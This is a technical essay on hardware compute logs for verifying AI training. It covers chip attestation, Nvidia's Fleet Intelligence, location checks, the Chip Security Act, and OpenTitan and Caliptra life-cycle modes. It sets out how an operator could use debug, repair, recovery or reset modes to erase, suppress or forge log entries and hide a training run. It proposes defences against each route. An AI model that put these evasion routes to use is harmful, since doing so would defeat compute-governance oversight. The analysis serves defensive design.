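SPDM doesn't define a compute log, but its messages have room for a log head. The chip can add up to 1,024 bytes of its own data, which is more than enough for a signed head, and the signature also covers these bytes. The verifier can send 8 bytes for the chip to repeat, which is too few for a 32-byte hash.

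Alternatively, the chip could use what DMTF calls a hash-extend measurement. This starts as a string of zeros, and the chip updates it in almost the same way as the chain hash described earlier. If the chip added every log entry, the value in the attestation would fix the whole sequence. In both cases, a protected part of the chip, not ordinary software, has to supply the value.

### How a chip reports its mode

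DMTF reserves one measurement block for the device's mode. The block has fields for six operational modes: manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return to the maker for repair, and decommissioned. Five more fields cover debugging. Non-invasive debugging generally means observing a chip, while invasive debugging can also stop it or change its contents.

| Was debugging active? | Non-invasive | Invasive |
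|---|---|---|
| Now | Has a field | Has a field |
| At any time since the last reset | Has a field | Has a field |
| At any time since the device left manufacturing mode | No field | Has a field |

Each of these fields has a partner field that shows whether the device can report that mode. A zero can therefore mean either "no" or "not reported". A verifier who ignored the partner fields might mistake a chip that doesn't report debugging for one that has never been debugged.

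A restart clears the record of debugging since the last reset. A verifier who resets a chip to get fresh measurements will also wipe those two fields, so the verifier should read them first.

The field that shows whether a chip has been invasively debugged since manufacture is the most useful one for a log, because an ordinary restart shouldn't clear it. But it holds only a yes or a no, so it reads the same for a chip that an engineer debugged for ten minutes two years ago as for one that the operator debugs every night. The verifier therefore also needs a log entry for each debugging session. DMTF's wording leaves some doubt about whether the period covered restarts when a chip returns to manufacturing mode and leaves it again.

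### What Nvidia's data-centre chips offer

Nvidia's chips already have several of the parts that attestation needs. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and its chips also have secure boot. Secure boot is also part of confidential computing, a set of features that protects code and data even from the machine's owner.

Baker and colleagues explain how confidential computing could help with verification. Both sides agree on a program in advance, the hardware runs it without leaking the data, and a signature shows that the results came from that program. The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing forms of confidential computing to pilot confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Huawei, Google and the chip designer Graphcore have also built or announced versions.

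None of this is a log, because the operator can run other jobs without confidential computing, just as it can run them without EQTY Lab's software. Nvidia's version also has a developer mode, which relaxes the protections for debugging. A verifier would have to confirm that the chip wasn't in this mode before relying on the protections.

NVIDIA (2025) describes how the company's network devices, which carry data between servers, send signed measurements through version 1.1 of SPDM. The capabilities it lists for these devices don't include fresh measurements, which suggests that a verifier may have to reset the devices to get new ones. A verifier can't infer from SPDM support which mode fields a device fills in, so it has to check this for each model of chip.

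Nvidia also runs the service that checks the results. The company says its Remote Attestation Service compares a chip's measurements with files of reference values called Reference Integrity Manifests. Nvidia makes the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and can decide whether a chip passes. A regulator could avoid having to trust the service by doing the comparison on its own computers, but it would still need Nvidia's reference values.

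### RAND's doubts

In a 2025 working paper for RAND, Baker and colleagues say they think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They criticise Nvidia's chips for lacking a hardware security module, a region of the chip used only for security. Nvidia instead uses a broader-purpose component called the GPU System Processor. Several experts they interviewed thought dedicated modules would improve security, because a simpler component is easier to secure.

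Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to try to break their products. Nvidia said at the time that it had no bug bounty programme, which would reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that do have one rarely pay more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. An operator hiding a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars could easily pay more for the same flaw.

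The track record is mixed. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the TPM, the standard security chip, despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Nvidia, Apple and SpaceX have had secure boot failures. But publicly known ways to bypass secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

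Fixing flaws in the circuits or read-only memory would require replacing the chips, which would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Much of this evidence comes from other companies' products, so it gives reason to doubt Nvidia's chips but doesn't prove that their attestation is broken. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing mechanisms may be secure enough. It would be unwise to base a treaty on that possibility without first paying skilled outsiders to attack the chips.

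### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started using attestation to help track its chips. In December 2025, the broadcaster TRT World reported that Nvidia had built a location-checking feature that customers could choose to install. The feature became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free chip-monitoring service that has been generally available since May 2026.

A program on the customer's server collects readings about the chips and sends them to an Nvidia-run cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program can read data but not change anything on the chip. It works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the two newer ones. For the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, it would provide readings without that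 cryptographic check.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service to show American export officials which chips they have and where. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The number of chips monitored is less than 3 per cent of the number that Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023 alone.

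Nvidia's announcement gave no timetable and didn't explain exactly how the company would check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

The location feature relies partly on how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

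maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can delay an answer to make a chip look further away, but can't make it look closer unless someone has copied its key to a machine near the server.

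The method needs servers near the major data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is very little compared with the value of the chips.

### Why a chip's location isn't a record of its use

The regulator could confirm that all 10,000 H100s are in the right building, with the right serial numbers and approved firmware, and still not know who used them or whether they spent the past ninety days serving users or training an undisclosed model. A foreign company can rent chips in another country without moving them, which is why the US government issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026. Ansari points out that export controls depend on checking how buyers use chips after the sale but don't provide a way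 to do it.

Fleet Intelligence's readings may contain some evidence of use, since TRT World reported that the software could measure computing performance. But the program that collects them runs on the customer's server, so a customer with something to hide might stop it, alter it or feed it false readings. Attestation can confirm a chip's identity and configuration, but this doesn't make every other reading from the same server reliable. Nvidia designed the service to help customers manage their chips. Customers have little reason to falsify readings they collect for themselves, but they have more reason to do so once a government uses the readings as evidence.

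An inventory would still help a verifier who has a proper log, because it supplies the chip count for the compute accounting described earlier. But the inventory has to include every chip, and Fleet Intelligence can report only on servers where someone has installed it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to require chip tracking since May 2025, when members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill's two main provisions would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The tracking requirement in the original bill would have taken effect 180 days after enactment.

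According to the news site Infobae, the bill accepts several ways of establishing a chip's location, including site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chip itself. The signals are reportedly the hardest to evade. A sworn statement gives a verifier little more than the self-reported figures it already has. The bill wouldn't let anyone disable a missing chip.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The reported version directs the Commerce Department to require location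 tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It wouldn't apply to clusters in the United States, and none of the reported duties would make a chip record what it computes.

The semiconductor industry opposed the bill. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked Congress to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements and to study their feasibility first. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, described the requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable.

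But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, although they put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on this.

Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which undermines the claim that tracking is unworkable. The objection still has some force for customers who try to deceive the system, because there is little public evidence on how well it resists them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate.

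China objects that tracking features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. Its top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. Transformer notes that timing a chip's replies requires neither.

This is a good argument about the method, but it doesn't show what is in the chip. The monitoring program is open source, so a Chinese buyer can read its code, but attestation wouldn't expose a backdoor in firmware that Nvidia itself had approved. Buyers who doubt Nvidia's denial may turn to suppliers such as Huawei, and would have more reason to if the chip also recorded their work.

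## Reset, debug, manufacturing and repair modes as routes to a false log

Even a chip with no hidden backdoor has official ways around its own protections, because factories, repair engineers and firmware developers need them. An operator who gained access to one of these might be able to erase log entries, stop the chip from writing them, or sign false ones.

The need for these modes starts in the factory, which has to find out which chips work. It usually runs a scan test, which links a chip's internal storage cells into long chains so that a machine can set and read their contents directly. A machine with that access could also read a secret key. The factory then has to load or generate the keys, so for a while the chip must allow writes to fuses that nobody should change later. After the sale, an engineer investigating why a chip keeps crashing may need to stop it mid-calculation and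 look at its memory. If an update fails halfway, the chip can't start normally and needs another way to load working firmware.

A vendor could leave out every mode that works after the sale, but would then have to write off $30,000 chips with faults it couldn't diagnose. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs, keep some of these modes and try to prevent anyone who enters them from using the chip's secrets.

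### OpenTitan's one-way states

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines the states a chip can be in and what each one allows:

| State | Runs code | Debugging | Factory tests | Possible next states, apart from scrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | No | No | Test-unlocked, with a token |
| Test-locked | No | No | No | Test-unlocked or a working state, with a token |
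| Test-unlocked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test-locked or repair without a token; a working state with one |
| Development | Yes | Yes | No | Repair, with a token |
| Production | Yes | No | No | Repair, with a token |
| Production-end | Yes | No | No | None |
| Repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Scrap | No | No | No | None |

The working states are development, production and production-end, and a chip can only ever enter one of them. The test-locked state protects chips in transit between factories.

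The chip stores its state in memory where a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that the codes for later states keep the bits already set and add more, so returning to an earlier state would require changing 1s back to 0s. At start-up the chip reads the code three times, once in reverse order, which makes it harder to falsify the reading with an electrical disturbance.

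A token is a 128-bit password. Every chip of a design uses the same token to leave the raw state, but each chip has its own repair token. A chip allows only 24 state changes in its lifetime, including failed attempts. It counts each attempt before checking the token, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't restore the attempt.

The limit is meant to prevent guessing, but a verifier could also use the count of attempts as evidence, since the count never falls and software can read it. Suppose a production chip had used five attempts when the verifier registered it and seven a year later. If the chip is still in the production state, somebody has tried twice to change its state and failed. A log could include this count in every head.

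### What happens to OpenTitan's keys

An OpenTitan chip has no identity key while it is in a raw or test state, because the hardware prevents anyone from loading the root secrets until the chip reaches a working state. If a factory shipped a chip in test mode by mistake, the chip couldn't sign an acceptable log entry.

The chip also uses its life-cycle state to derive its keys, so moving from production to repair changes the keys even though the root secret stays the same. This is meant to stop the chip's maker, which holds the repair tokens, from unlocking a customer's chip and impersonating the customer. According to OpenTitan's documentation, nobody can ever re-create the production keys after the move to repair.

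The production keys stay secret only if nobody can read the root key. OpenTitan's access tables let the chip's hardware, but not its software, read that key in the repair state, where scan tests are available again. OpenTitan acknowledges that a malicious person could use scan tests to bypass software restrictions in the test states. If that also worked in the repair state, someone might extract the root key, combine it with the other inputs, and calculate the production keys on another computer. The tables don't rule out this attack, but a verifier should pay someone to test whether it works.

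Before a chip enters the repair state, the hardware erases everything the owner has stored in its flash memory and confirms the erasure. This makes sense if the owner is honest and the maker might pry. For a compute log, the owner is the operator, and the erased data may include the log. An operator with a repair token could destroy a year of entries by sacrificing one chip, which can never return to production.

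Scrapping a chip is easier still, because it requires no token. Afterwards the only working part is an interface that reports the chip's state. The production-end state rules out repair but not scrapping, so none of these states can guarantee that a log stored only on the chip will survive. At most, they can guarantee that a chip that loses its log through scrapping won't be used again.

### Caliptra's temporary debug unlock

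OpenTitan doesn't allow temporary debugging in production. Such debugging would at least have to expire after a set time and number of restarts, and use a fresh random number for each request. OpenTitan considers it too dangerous even with these safeguards, because an outsider could take control of the chip without its processor detecting it.

Caliptra accepts that risk and reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle controller with some changes, such as a manufacturing state in which the factory loads the secrets. CHIPS Alliance also requires someone to set a physical pin before a chip can enter the repair or scrap state. This should stop a remote attacker, but not an operator who has physical access to the chip.

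In the manufacturing state, a password is enough to open debugging, which CHIPS Alliance justifies by pointing out that the chip is still in an authorised facility. A chip in production requires a signature:

1. Someone sets a debug pin before the chip starts. Software can't do this on its own.

2. The hardware erases its working copies of the factory secret and the owner's random values before it opens any debug connection.

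3. The chip sends out its 32-byte identifier and a 48-byte random number.

4. The person requesting access signs this challenge with two keys, one elliptic-curve and one ML-DSA, and returns both signatures and both public keys.

5. The chip compares a hash of the public keys with the hash stored for the requested level of access. If that matches and the signatures are valid, it grants that level.

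Caliptra has eight debug levels by default, each with its own approved keys. Level 0 unlocks Caliptra itself, and the company that builds Caliptra into its chip decides what the other levels unlock.

CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification says in one place that step 2 leaves the secrets "irreversibly destroyed" and in another that it clears them temporarily. The second description fits the rest of the design better. The scrambled factory secret stays in the fuses, and Caliptra allows a chip to return from debugging to normal production after a cold boot (a start with the power fully off). The chip should then derive the same keys as before.

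While debugging is enabled, the factory secret reverts to a publicly known value and the chip clears its key store. The debug state also changes the firmware's keys and appears in the certificate for the first firmware, so an entry signed during the session shouldn't pass as an ordinary one. NCC Group (2023), a security company that reviewed Caliptra, aimed to test whether certificates created under debug could still lead back to the vendor-signed identity. The risk is therefore recognised, but this test goal isn't evidence that the protection works.

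Caliptra keeps a running hash of the firmware and settings it has used, including whether debugging was open, but the hash covers only the period since the last cold boot. A chip can't leave debugging without a cold boot, so the restart that brings the key back also clears the measurements that would have revealed the debug session. Unless the chip makes a permanent record elsewhere, a verifier who challenges it later will see a normal production chip.

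The operator could still exploit the session in two ways without the key. If the rest of the chip can run workloads while Caliptra is in debug mode, the operator could run some that never enter the log. And if any of the eight levels allows changes to the log's storage or counter, the operator could restore both to last week's values and then switch the chip off and on. The chip would continue from those values and sign the next entry with its genuine key. Erasing the key at the start of the session doesn't prevent this, because the operator doesn't need to sign anything until the session is over.

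### Seven events that a log has to distinguish

People use the word "reset" for several operations that affect a log very differently. An ordinary restart clears the working memory and runs the same firmware with the same keys, while a factory reset also clears stored data. After a firmware downgrade, the chip keeps its data but runs older firmware. A recovery boot loads firmware from an external source when the usual copy doesn't work.

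Debug access lets someone watch or control a chip from outside. A repair unlock opens nearly everything for diagnosis, ideally on the condition that the chip never returns to service. Returning a chip to its manufacturing state would be worse, because someone could then load new secrets into a chip that the verifier had already registered.

| Event | What the operator could gain | Would old log heads expose it? | Trace that should remain |
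|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restart | Lose the last unsaved entry; clear temporary debug records | Only if a head covered the lost entry | Higher restart count |
| Factory reset | Erase the log | Yes | New log generation, if the chip records one |
| Firmware downgrade | Suppress entries, or forge them through an old flaw | No | Different firmware hash and signing key |
| Recovery boot | Same as a downgrade; clone the key if the recovery code is flawed | No | Recovery mode in the attestation, but possibly nothing after an attack |
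| Debug access | Suppress entries; forge them if the key still works; erase them if the counter can fall | Only changes to entries that a head covers | Debug flag until the next cold boot; a lasting mark only if the chip stores one |
| Return to manufacturing state | Load a known secret and clone the key; reset the counter | Only a break with the old log | Possibly none, so the chip should make the return impossible |
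| Repair unlock | Erase the log; perhaps read remaining secrets | Yes, for entries that a head covers | Permanent change of state |

Old log heads are good for detecting erasure, but they don't help against an operator who leaves the existing log alone and suppresses or forges later entries, because the new entries still follow correctly from the old ones.

A properly authorised factory reset can still be a problem. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner wipes its secrets from the chip and signs a request to unlock ownership, after which the chip can accept a new owner. This is sensible for selling a used chip but a problem for a compute log, because the party that signs the request may want the log to disappear.

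Caliptra defends well against firmware downgrades. Its fuses hold a minimum security version, and the chip refuses any older firmware. An operator might want to switch this check off, which a one-bit fuse allows, but Caliptra includes that fuse's setting in its measurements, so a verifier can reject any chip with the check off.

Caliptra can also change firmware without restarting. Say a chip goes from version A to B and then to C, and B turns out to have a serious flaw. Comparing the version at start-up with the current one would show only A and C. Caliptra's running hash also covers B. CHIPS Alliance explains that B could have tampered with other measurements held in memory but couldn't have removed itself from the hash. A cold boot erases this evidence too, so a compute log should permanently record every firmware change, including those made without a restart.

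### Manufacturing mode on shipped laptops

In 2018, the security company Positive Technologies found that Apple had shipped MacBooks with an Intel factory mode still enabled. The mode belonged to Intel's Management Engine, a small separate computer in the chipset that can reach almost all the data on the machine. Only motherboard makers were supposed to use the mode, but Positive Technologies said that many manufacturers didn't switch it off.

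An attacker with administrator rights could use the mode to make the engine's firmware storage writable, install an older version with flaws that Intel had already fixed, and exploit those flaws to run their own code on the engine. Apple's firmware had an extra safeguard that stopped the operating system from loading if the storage was writable, but the researchers found an undocumented command that bypassed it.

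Apple had released a fix for macOS High Sierra by 18 June 2018, when IT Security Guru (2018) published the researchers' statement. Owners of other affected computers had to ask the manufacturer how to close the mode, and Positive Technologies released a tool for checking whether it was open. AppleInsider's *Apple left Intel processor management and testing tools unlocked for years* reports that the Lenovo Yoga and ThinkPad notebooks in the researchers' tests didn't have the problem. The flaw depended on whether the computer maker had finished the last step of production, so not every computer with an Intel processor had it.

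As with AMD's EntrySign flaw, the need for administrator rights wouldn't stop an operator. Updating the firmware wasn't enough, because anyone who could write to the storage could undo the update. A minimum firmware version set in fuses would address the rollback part of the problem.

An OpenTitan chip mistakenly left in a test state at the factory would have no identity key, but a Caliptra chip mistakenly left in the manufacturing state could already have one, because the factory loads the secrets in that state. The Caliptra chip's certificate would carry a "not secure" flag, which helps only if the verifier checks it and refuses the chip.

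### The recovery boot on Nvidia's Tegra X1

The Tegra flaw was worse because it was in code that nobody could update. Nvidia's Tegra X1, a mobile processor used in the Nintendo Switch games console, has permanent boot code with a recovery mode that accepts data over USB. In April 2018, Katherine Temkin, a security researcher with a project that studied the console, disclosed that this mode had a buffer overflow, meaning it could write incoming data past the end of the memory reserved for it.

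An attacker could use the overflow to run their own code before the chip had locked anything. According to Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, this compromised the chip's entire root of trust and made it possible to extract secrets burned into the fuses. *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists some Tegra processors released before 2016 as affected and notes that an attacker needs physical access to the device's USB connection.

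The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) called the flaw unpatchable, but device makers could still block access to it. Cisco (2018), which used the Tegra X1 in some of its products, released an update that permanently disabled recovery mode. This also prevented anyone from using the mode for legitimate recovery.

For a compute log, this combination would be close to the worst case. The operator has physical access, and someone who extracts a chip's secrets may be able to sign as that chip from any computer. Cisco's method would stop later attacks but wouldn't help if a key had already been stolen, and an operator could delay the update until it had copied the key. As with Infineon's weak keys, the verifier could rely only on entries that a witness had covered before the earliest plausible theft. It would also need new chips or a separate device to sign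 the logs.

These cases show that experienced companies have left a factory mode open and put a serious bug in a recovery mode, which is reason enough to test both modes before relying on a chip's log. Neither case involved a data-centre AI chip, so they don't show that the H100 has similar flaws.

### When the falsification would be undetectable

A privileged mode can let an operator falsify a log without detection. This becomes possible if any one of the following is true, though each allows a different kind of fraud:

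- The log key survives, and the operator can use it. The operator can then sign invented entries. If it can copy the key, it can go on doing so after the chip has returned to normal. Sending heads to a witness doesn't help much, because the operator can produce false heads on schedule.

- The counter can fall. The operator can remove real entries and let the chip continue from an earlier point, even if the key was unavailable during the session. As with an ordinary rollback, witnesses limit the damage and a counter made of one-time fuses prevents it.

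- The mode leaves no signed mark. The chip can then work without logging, and nothing in the log distinguishes this from being switched off. The verifier may see that time is missing but can't tell what happened during it.

If the same 10,000 H100s had a debug mode that could still run workloads, the operator could put every chip into it for eight hours a day over ninety days. At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster would do about 10^25 operations in those hours, enough to reach the EU's threshold.

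If each chip made a permanent, signed record of every session, the verifier would find 90 sessions per chip and 900,000 in all, which the operator could not explain as routine fault-finding. Without those records, the verifier would see only 960 entries a day per chip instead of 1,440. The operator could claim that it switched the chips off at night to save electricity, and the verifier would need power readings or other outside evidence to disprove the claim.

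If the operator could also use the keys, it could fill each day's gap with 480 false entries about serving users. The log would be complete, correctly chained and up to date, but it would lack the mark because the operator had chosen not to write it. Before opening the debug connection, the hardware should therefore make the mark itself, in storage that the connection can't change. The chip could copy the mark into the log after the next restart.

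### If the vendor colludes

A well-made chip destroys or disables its key before it opens a privileged mode. This is the usual defence against these routes, and it is a good one against an operator acting alone. With Caliptra, that operator would also need a signed authorisation for each session, because the chip issues a new random challenge every time. In the example above, somebody would have to sign 900,000 challenges, which an honest vendor would almost certainly notice.

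A colluding vendor could sign every debug request, or give the operator the private key that approves debugging. But if the chip is honestly made, this gives the operator only what the debug mode allows, and the hardware still clears the secrets first, whatever the vendor signs. OpenTitan's design is also meant to withstand a maker who misuses repair tokens. Clearing the secrets therefore still protects the log if a vendor joins the fraud after making sound chips, provided that the operator can't use debug mode to reach the log's counter or the record of each session.

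The verifier could reduce this risk by ending the vendor's sole control over unlocking. Petrie and Aarne want updates to require approval from enough parties named in advance, and the same rule could apply to debug requests. A stricter option is to do without these modes. An OpenTitan chip in the production-end state allows neither debugging nor repair. Caliptra's state of the same name still accepts a signed debug request, so a verifier can't rely on the name alone.

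The reply fails if the vendor was dishonest when it designed or made the chip. Besides keeping copies of the factory secrets, the vendor could leave out the circuit that clears the keys or add an unlock that isn't in the published design. The chip would then report, with a valid signature, that debug access had never been opened.

OpenTitan's protections also depend on an assumption in its provisioning document that the foundry and the company that packages and tests the chips won't collude to attack the chips' identities. The document considers some ways to limit the damage if they do. The assumption is reasonable for two private firms with separate customers, but much less so if both answer to the operator's government.

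Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips adopt highly vetted, open-source security hardware. This would let both sides examine the rules for clearing keys and opening debug modes, and find honest mistakes before production. Until they can also check what the factory built, a verifier who suspects the vendor shouldn't assume that the chip destroys its key before opening a debug mode, because the only evidence comes from the vendor.

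## Resets that need authorisation and leave a record

A verifier can't forbid all resets, because some repairs require them, so it needs a way to tell whether someone is repairing a broken chip or erasing a log to hide what it recorded. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne want data centres to control access during maintenance so that nobody can use maintenance to disguise tampering.

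Nobody seems to have published a full procedure for resetting a compute log, but most of the parts exist in other designs. Put together, they might work like this:

1. Closing the old log. The chip writes a closing entry, signs a final log head and sends it to a witness, along with a sealed copy of the log. It waits for a signed acknowledgement before going any further.

2. Request. The operator asks for permission to open the chip. The request names the chip, its log generation, the mode the engineers need, the reason and the final log head. It also includes a fresh random number from the chip, so that the operator can't collect approvals in advance or use one twice.

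3. Approval. Suppose five parties hold approval keys and any three are enough. Each party that agrees signs the request, and the signatures together form a token, which opens one mode on one chip for, say, 48 hours. The chip measures this time in its own clock ticks, and discards the random number if it loses power before the token arrives.

4. Registration. The token goes into a public register, built as a hash tree like the logs of website certificates. The chip rejects any token that comes without proof of registration.

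5. Locking the old log. The hardware raises the log generation by one, erases the log key, and only then opens the mode. If the power fails halfway, the chip has already left the old generation and can't return to it.

6. Starting the new log. After the repair, the chip returns to normal operation with a new log key, which needs a new certificate. The first entry in the new log contains the old log's final head and a hash of the token, so a verifier can follow the chip's history from one generation to the next.

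The token has to expire because nobody can reliably revoke it. Petrie and colleagues likewise argue that switching chips off remotely requires a permission that expires, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block a "stop" signal.

| Step | Closest published design | What that design leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the old log | Schneier and Kelsey's closing record; Shavit's wait for an acknowledgement | Neither is part of a reset |
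| Request | CHIPS Alliance's challenge for debug access | The reason and the log head |
| Approval | Petrie and Aarne's multi-party approval | It covers firmware updates, not resets |
| Registration | Laurie and colleagues' certificate logs | Reset tokens |
| Locking the old log | CHIPS Alliance's clearing of secrets before debugging | A log generation; the keys also come back after a restart |
| Starting the new log | No direct precedent | |

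If the chip derives each log key from its permanent secret and the log generation number, raising the number produces a new key, and the chip can't derive the old one again unless the number falls. As with OpenTitan's repair state, this works only if nobody can read the permanent secret while the chip is open.

One-time fuses would suit the generation number because resets are rare. Sixty-four fuses would allow 64 resets, probably more than any chip will need. O'Gara and colleagues describe numbered licences that a chip checks against a counter to detect any used twice or out of order. Reset tokens could work the same way. A chip in generation 3 would accept only a token for generation 4, and that token could not be used again.

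### Counting the approvals

Petrie and Aarne include a short program for what they call "k of n" approval, in which a device accepts a firmware update if at least k of n listed parties have signed it. The device stores the n public keys and the number k. When an update arrives, it does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the firmware.

2. It goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from a party that isn't on the list or that it has already counted.

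3. It checks each remaining signature against that party's public key and the hash. If the signature is valid, it adds the party to a set.

4. It accepts the update as soon as the set has k members. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

Suppose an update needs valid signatures from three different parties on a list of five, A to E. The device receives two valid signatures from A, one from an unlisted party F, an invalid one from B, and valid ones from C and D. It accepts the update when it reaches D's signature, because A, C and D are three different listed parties with valid signatures. If the device counted duplicates, A could approve the update alone by signing three times.

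The signatures in this program cover only the firmware, so they are valid on every device with the same list of approvers. This is convenient for updates but would be dangerous for resets, because a single approval could be used to reset 100,000 chips. For a reset, the approvers should sign a hash of the whole request, including the chip's identity and its random number.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different changes could need different majorities. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a setting within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. An update could also change the list of approvers. A scheme that may run for decades needs some way to do this, but a dishonest majority could use it to rewrite the list once instead of approving thousands of suspicious resets. Changing the list or the value of k should therefore take at least as many signatures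 as anything else the approvers can do.

### What 4,000 extra resets would look like

Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and repairs 5 per cent of them each year, the rate assumed earlier for replacements. If every repair needs a reset, the register will show 5,000 resets a year. The operator then uses 4,000 working chips for a hidden training run. At 40 per cent of full speed, these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 72 days. To erase the logs, the operator reports all 4,000 chips as faulty and has them reset.

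The register now shows 9,000 resets, an increase of 80 per cent. If chips failed independently of each other, the yearly total would normally vary by only about 70 in either direction. But a bad batch or a leaking cooling system could break hundreds of chips at once, so the verifier would have to allow for more variation than that. It could also ask to inspect the claimed cause, such as the leak.

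A patient operator could spread the resets over several years. If the verifier ignored any increase below 10 per cent, the operator could add 500 false repairs a year and would need eight years to wipe all 4,000 chips. The verifier can make this harder by checking the reset rate of each hall separately. If the hidden run used 4,000 of the 5,000 chips in one hall, resetting them within a year would give that hall a reset rate of at least 80 per cent.

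The verifier can tell from the count that something is wrong, but not what the operator erased. The sealed copy from the first step preserves the erased records. At 105 MB per chip per year, the logs of 5,000 chips come to about 525 GB for each year they cover, which fits on a single disk. The chip could encrypt the copy so that opening it takes both the operator and the verifier, and a refusal would count against the operator.

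Fewer repairs would also make false ones easier to spot. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips and leaving the failed ones where they are, much as solid-state drives work around worn-out memory. If this cut the number of genuine repairs from 5,000 to 1,000, adding the same 4,000 false ones would raise the total fivefold. But the verifier must also count scrapped and missing chips, or the operator will scrap the chips whose logs it wants to hide.

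### Time outside approved firmware

An operator might also try to avoid the procedure. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that goes up by one in every clock cycle a chip runs without properly signed firmware. They offer it as an example, in one sentence of a footnote, so most of the design is still open.

The counter's range, like that of the certificate count, has to be large enough that it doesn't return to zero too soon. At two billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would take almost 300 years.

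Storing the count is harder, because it has to survive a power cut and no permanent memory can save a new value two billion times a second. The chip could count cycles in working memory and use fuses for the lasting record. It might burn one fuse after the first minute outside approved firmware and another after each further hour, so a four-hour repair would use four fuses. A chip with 1,000 fuses could spend about six weeks in total outside approved firmware, after which it should run only approved firmware.

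The verifier could use the counters to set an upper limit on unlogged computing. If 5,000 repairs take four hours each, the counters would total 20,000 chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could do about 7 × 10^22 operations in that time, less than 1 per cent of the EU's threshold. A total near 2.8 million chip-hours would be enough for a whole run at the threshold.

A valid vendor signature is too weak a test for this purpose, because old firmware without a logging function may still have one. The counter should run whenever the chip lacks firmware that the verifier currently accepts, and in every privileged mode. The safest design starts the counter when the power comes on and stops it only after the start-up check succeeds. Even then, the counter couldn't detect code that takes over the chip after that check.

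### How casinos clear a slot machine

Gambling regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. A slot machine keeps running totals, called meters, of the money that passes through it. Sometimes its memory fails and a technician has to wipe it. Virginia defines such a "RAM clear" as a process that sets a machine's meters, configuration or stored data to zero. As with a compute log, the people who wipe the memory may gain from doing so.

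The Pennsylvania Code's *RAM clear* section requires a casino to give at least 48 hours' notice of a planned clear, and a second notice immediately beforehand. Both notices go to the operator of the state's central control computer and to compliance representatives at the casino. This is weaker than k-of-n approval because the rule doesn't require anyone's consent. But outsiders know when to watch, and they can compare the number of clears with the number they expect.

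Maine allows a casino's licensed technician to clear a machine without an inspector present. According to the Maine Gambling Control Board's *Work Orders Process*, the technician fills in a form and provides evidence of the clearing, such as a printout showing its date and time or a record of the jackpot amounts. An inspector then verifies the information, seals the machine, and files the signed form under a tracking number. The record is therefore kept outside the machine, but the technician who cleared the machine supplies much of it.

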